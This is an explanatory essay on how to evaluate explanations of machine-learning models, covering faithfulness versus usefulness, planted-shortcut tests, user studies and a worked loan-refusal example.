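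Researchers should also avoid evaluating explanations by comparing them with human annotations. Suppose a model classifies the review "Not bad at all" as negative because of the word "bad". Annotators can mark the words that make the review positive, but they have no sensible reason to call it negative. An explanation that highlights "bad" is right about the model and would help a developer fix it, but it matches no human annotation. Human annotations are therefore least useful for a model's mistakes, which are often what developers most want to understand.

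Researchers should subject built-in explanations to the same tests as post-hoc ones, as the dispute over attention showed. They also should not treat how well people perform with an explanation as a measure of its faithfulness. This is the least obvious guideline because better decisions look like evidence that people have learned something about the model.

### Random words that improve decisions

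Jacovi and Goldberg defend this guideline with an imaginary program that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model classifies 100 film reviews and gets 80 right. Without highlights, users accept 75% of both its right and its wrong answers. With highlights, they accept 90% of the answers with highlighted content words and 30% of those with highlighted punctuation.

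| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Random highlights | 72 | 14 | 86 |

The users do much better, but they have learned nothing true about how the model classifies reviews. They may believe that it relied on "cinema" in one review and on a comma in another. An erasure test would expose this, because deleting the highlighted content word would change the output no more, on average, than deleting another content word at random.

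The example is extreme, because a program that could detect the model's errors could reverse those answers and get every review right. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance. Such a correlation could arise by accident if short, simple reviews were easier to classify and also produced tidier highlights.

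They write that better performance indicates only such a correlation. This goes a little too far, because faithful explanations can improve decisions too. For example, a doctor who learns that a network relied on a marker in the corner of an X-ray has a good reason to reject its diagnosis. But a researcher who measured only performance could not tell whether an improvement came from a faithful explanation.

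### The case for usefulness

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They think the best evidence comes from people doing the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and suggest comparing the model's explanations with ones people wrote.

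If that is too expensive, researchers can give laypeople a simpler task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. Researchers can also use a formal measure that doesn't require participants, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly when earlier experiments with people have validated the measure.

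Asking people to choose the better of two explanations measures plausibility. Asking them to predict the model's output from an explanation comes closer to measuring faithfulness, although they can predict it well even when the explanation names the wrong feature.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are necessary because developers cannot fully specify goals such as fairness and safety, so people need to see a model's reasoning to check whether it is sound. An explanation allows this check only if it describes that reasoning, which limits how far usefulness can replace faithfulness. A lender's explanation that conceals the model's use of gender might help staff work faster, but people could not use it to check whether the model is fair.

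In a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations should be useful, and that faithfulness is typically necessary for this but rarely sufficient. For example, a heatmap may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist has already found, but not help with the diagnosis or with what to do next. They want experiments to measure whether explanations help people do better at a specific task, "rather than whether users find them plausible, satisfying, or faithful". Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they think users' opinions are the wrong measure.

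They also found that, among 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed to include a user study, and 11% claimed to give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. So at least about 45% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness without claiming to formally define what they were trying to achieve.

These figures are rough. A language model read the papers and answered yes-or-no questions about them. When Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. If the model wrongly answered yes for 12% of the papers without a user study, it would have found user studies in about 12% of papers even if there were none. It probably makes fewer mistakes on a question as simple as whether a paper includes a user study. The 56% counts every paper that claims to have tested faithfulness,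 even if the test was poor. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

### How far the two views can be combined

The views are compatible if each kind of evidence is used for a different purpose. The intended use determines which claims an explanation must include. Tests on the model show whether those claims are true, and experiments with people show whether knowing them helps.

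Moshkovitz and colleagues allow one exception. Faithfulness may be unnecessary if a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

Researchers still disagree about faithfulness scores that don't predict how well people do at any real task. Moshkovitz and colleagues call measures without a proven link to such tasks "mathematically precise but practically meaningless", and want researchers to establish the link before using a measure in place of human evaluation. On Jacovi and Goldberg's view, such a score could still be a good measure of faithfulness. Their view is stronger when somebody needs the true grounds of a decision, because an explanation that conceals discrimination, for example, is wrong even if correcting it improves nobody's performance.

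### Making a claim that can fail

An evaluator should first turn the explanation into a statement that could be false. As Shanklin and colleagues showed, a list of features could mean either that those features were enough for the decision or that the decision depended on them.

An evaluation also has to test what an explanation implies by leaving things out. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant which changes to her income, job tenure and loan would have got her approved, but deliberately leaves out that being a man would also have been enough. A tester will find the problem only by checking the implied claim that gender made no difference.

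The evaluator also needs a test that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the test must use evidence that the explanation cannot influence. Changing the input and running the model again meets this condition, unlike asking a language model whether its own explanation is accurate.

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested explanations by checking their claims against the model. The study used data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and a model that predicts who will develop Alzheimer's disease. Kamalov hid the results of up to four expensive tests, such as brain scans, and had language models write reports explaining the predictions. If a report stated, for example, that a missing scan would change the prediction, Kamalov put the scan back and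 ran the model again.

Such statements were right only 27% to 41% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Checking them against the model and correcting them raised their accuracy to 69% for freely downloadable language models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. But the checking program missed most errors about whether a result had raised or lowered the risk, and the downloadable models did not improve on statements about this.

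*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests an explanation by having a language model derive five predictions from it, each about what the explained model would do if the situation changed in some way. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that are correct. A vague explanation might score well because it implies little that could be refuted, so the paper scores informativeness separately.

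Plausibility also needs its own score, because averaging it with faithfulness would hide the difference between a surprising truth about asthma and a comforting falsehood about vital signs. An explanation that scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for plausibility averages 0.6, as does one with the scores reversed.

### Controls and planted rules

A score means little without a comparison, so evaluators should run the explanation method on a randomised model as well, and score random explanations of the same length. Experiments with people should include a placebo explanation about as long and fluent as the real one. Evaluators can also run a method twice with different random seeds to see whether the explanation changes. Martens and colleagues warn that a common approximate version of SHAP can give two different sets of important features for the same decision.

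An evaluator can't learn the right explanation from these controls, but researchers can know it in advance if they plant a rule in the model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up words into some of a model's training texts and made the label depend on those words. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In harder versions, a word affected the label only if another was also present, or the label depended on the order of two words.

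They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts labelled by the rule, these models were right almost 100% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The planted words therefore determined the answer, so a faithful explanation should rank them highest. This method is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines because it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about what counts as a good reason.

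The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were planted in short sentences from film reviews. BERT and LSTM are two kinds of network. The sentences average about 20 words, so a random ranking would put a single planted word first about 5% of the time.

| Explanation method | Model | One word | Two words together | Two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 99% | 99% | 100% |
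| Size of the gradient | LSTM | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 100% | 76% | 92% |

The size of the gradient worked better for BERT, and multiplying the gradient by the input worked better for the LSTM. A method that succeeded with one planted word did not always succeed with two. An evaluator should therefore plant a rule that resembles the fault they are worried about, in the same kind of model that people will use. Each figure comes from a single training run. A planted rule is also much more clear-cut than most of what a model learns, so a method that finds it may still miss reasons spread over many words.

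### Measuring decisions instead of trust

Experiments with people should measure whether participants accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that asking participants whether they trust the model can favour the worse explanation. Participants in the study judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in a photographed meal. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave them advice and explained it with either photographs of similar meals or a list of ingredients.

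Participants trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the photographs. In a separate experiment where people only had to predict the AI's answer, they trusted and preferred the photographs. A simplified task can therefore be misleading even about which explanations people will prefer in the real task.

Evaluators should also report results for correct and incorrect AI advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but made no reliable difference to their rejection of incorrect advice, which was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. At these rates, explanations would raise the share of good decisions from 63.9% to 67.2% if the AI were right 80% of the time, but would lower it slightly, from 46.0% to 45.1%, if the AI were right only 20%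 of the time. The paper warns against taking its result as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

### A refused loan

Suppose an American bank's model refuses a woman a loan, and the bank's letter gives two reasons: missed payments and recent applications for credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the lending rules from the US consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), requires the reasons to be accurate and forbids a lender to leave out a principal one. The letter therefore claims that both factors counted against her and implies that no other factor was a principal reason.

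A tester changes one of the rejected applicant's factors at a time to the value of an applicant who only just passed, then runs the model again. Shanklin and colleagues favour this kind of comparison because the letter should show where she fell short of approval. Apart from the zero for gender, the numbers below are based on one of their examples.

| Factor changed | Fall in her risk score |
|---|---|
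| Missed payments | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | 2.5 |
| Length of credit history | 4 |
| Share of card limit in use | 4 |
| Gender | 0 |

Both stated reasons counted against her, but the letter leaves out two factors that made a bigger difference, her short history and heavy card use. The bank might reply that these factors raise the score only when they occur together. Its method splits the 4 points they add equally, so each factor gets 2 and ranks below the stated reasons. But if the bank has recorded her card balance incorrectly, correcting it would lower her score more than correcting either stated reason, and nothing in the letter would lead her to check it.

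The CFPB's comment doesn't settle which ranking is right, but it allows four reasons, so the bank can avoid the problem here by naming all four factors.

The tester should also change factors in pairs, because changing one at a time would miss a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. The zero for gender applies only to this applicant, and another factor could still stand in for gender.

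The bank also has to evaluate the program that writes its letters. It can run the program on a scrambled copy of the model to see whether the letters change. It can also compare the letters with ones that give randomly chosen reasons. If the model scores ten factors and four are principal reasons, four picked at random will be the right ones less than 1% of the time. A form letter that always gives the four most common reasons is harder to beat. If the program is right for 70% of refused applicants and the form letter for 65%, the program identifies little about individual applicants beyond what is typical of those refused.

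Her loan refusal involved two factors that matter only in combination, so the bank should plant a rule of that kind in a copy of the model. It can add one or both of two meaningless codes to copies of old records, mark the loan as unpaid if both codes appear and as repaid otherwise, and train the copy of the model on these and the original records. The bank should then check that the copy follows the rule and see whether the letters name both codes. A letter that cites only missed payments would convince most readers, but it would omit the codes that caused the refusal.

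Finally, the bank tests the letters on volunteers. Each volunteer gets a credit file and a refusal, and half of the refusals result from a wrong entry in the file. Some volunteers get a placebo letter: "We refused your application because our assessment did not support approval." Suppose these are the results.

| Letter | Disputed a mistaken refusal | Accepted a sound refusal | Found the letter convincing |
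|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Placebo | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Two reasons | 35% | 75% | 70% |
| Four reasons | 60% | 75% | 55% |

The placebo made people accept more of both correct and mistaken refusals, so it did not help them tell the difference. If the bank chose the most convincing letter, it would keep the one with two reasons. But the letter with four reasons did far more to help people find mistakes, and tests on the model had already shown that it was more complete.

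If some volunteers don't understand "share of card limit in use", the bank can reword it, but new wording can change the claim. Under the CFPB's comment, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. "Too short a period of residence" also implies that a longer stay would have helped, so the bank would have to test that on the model before sending the letter.
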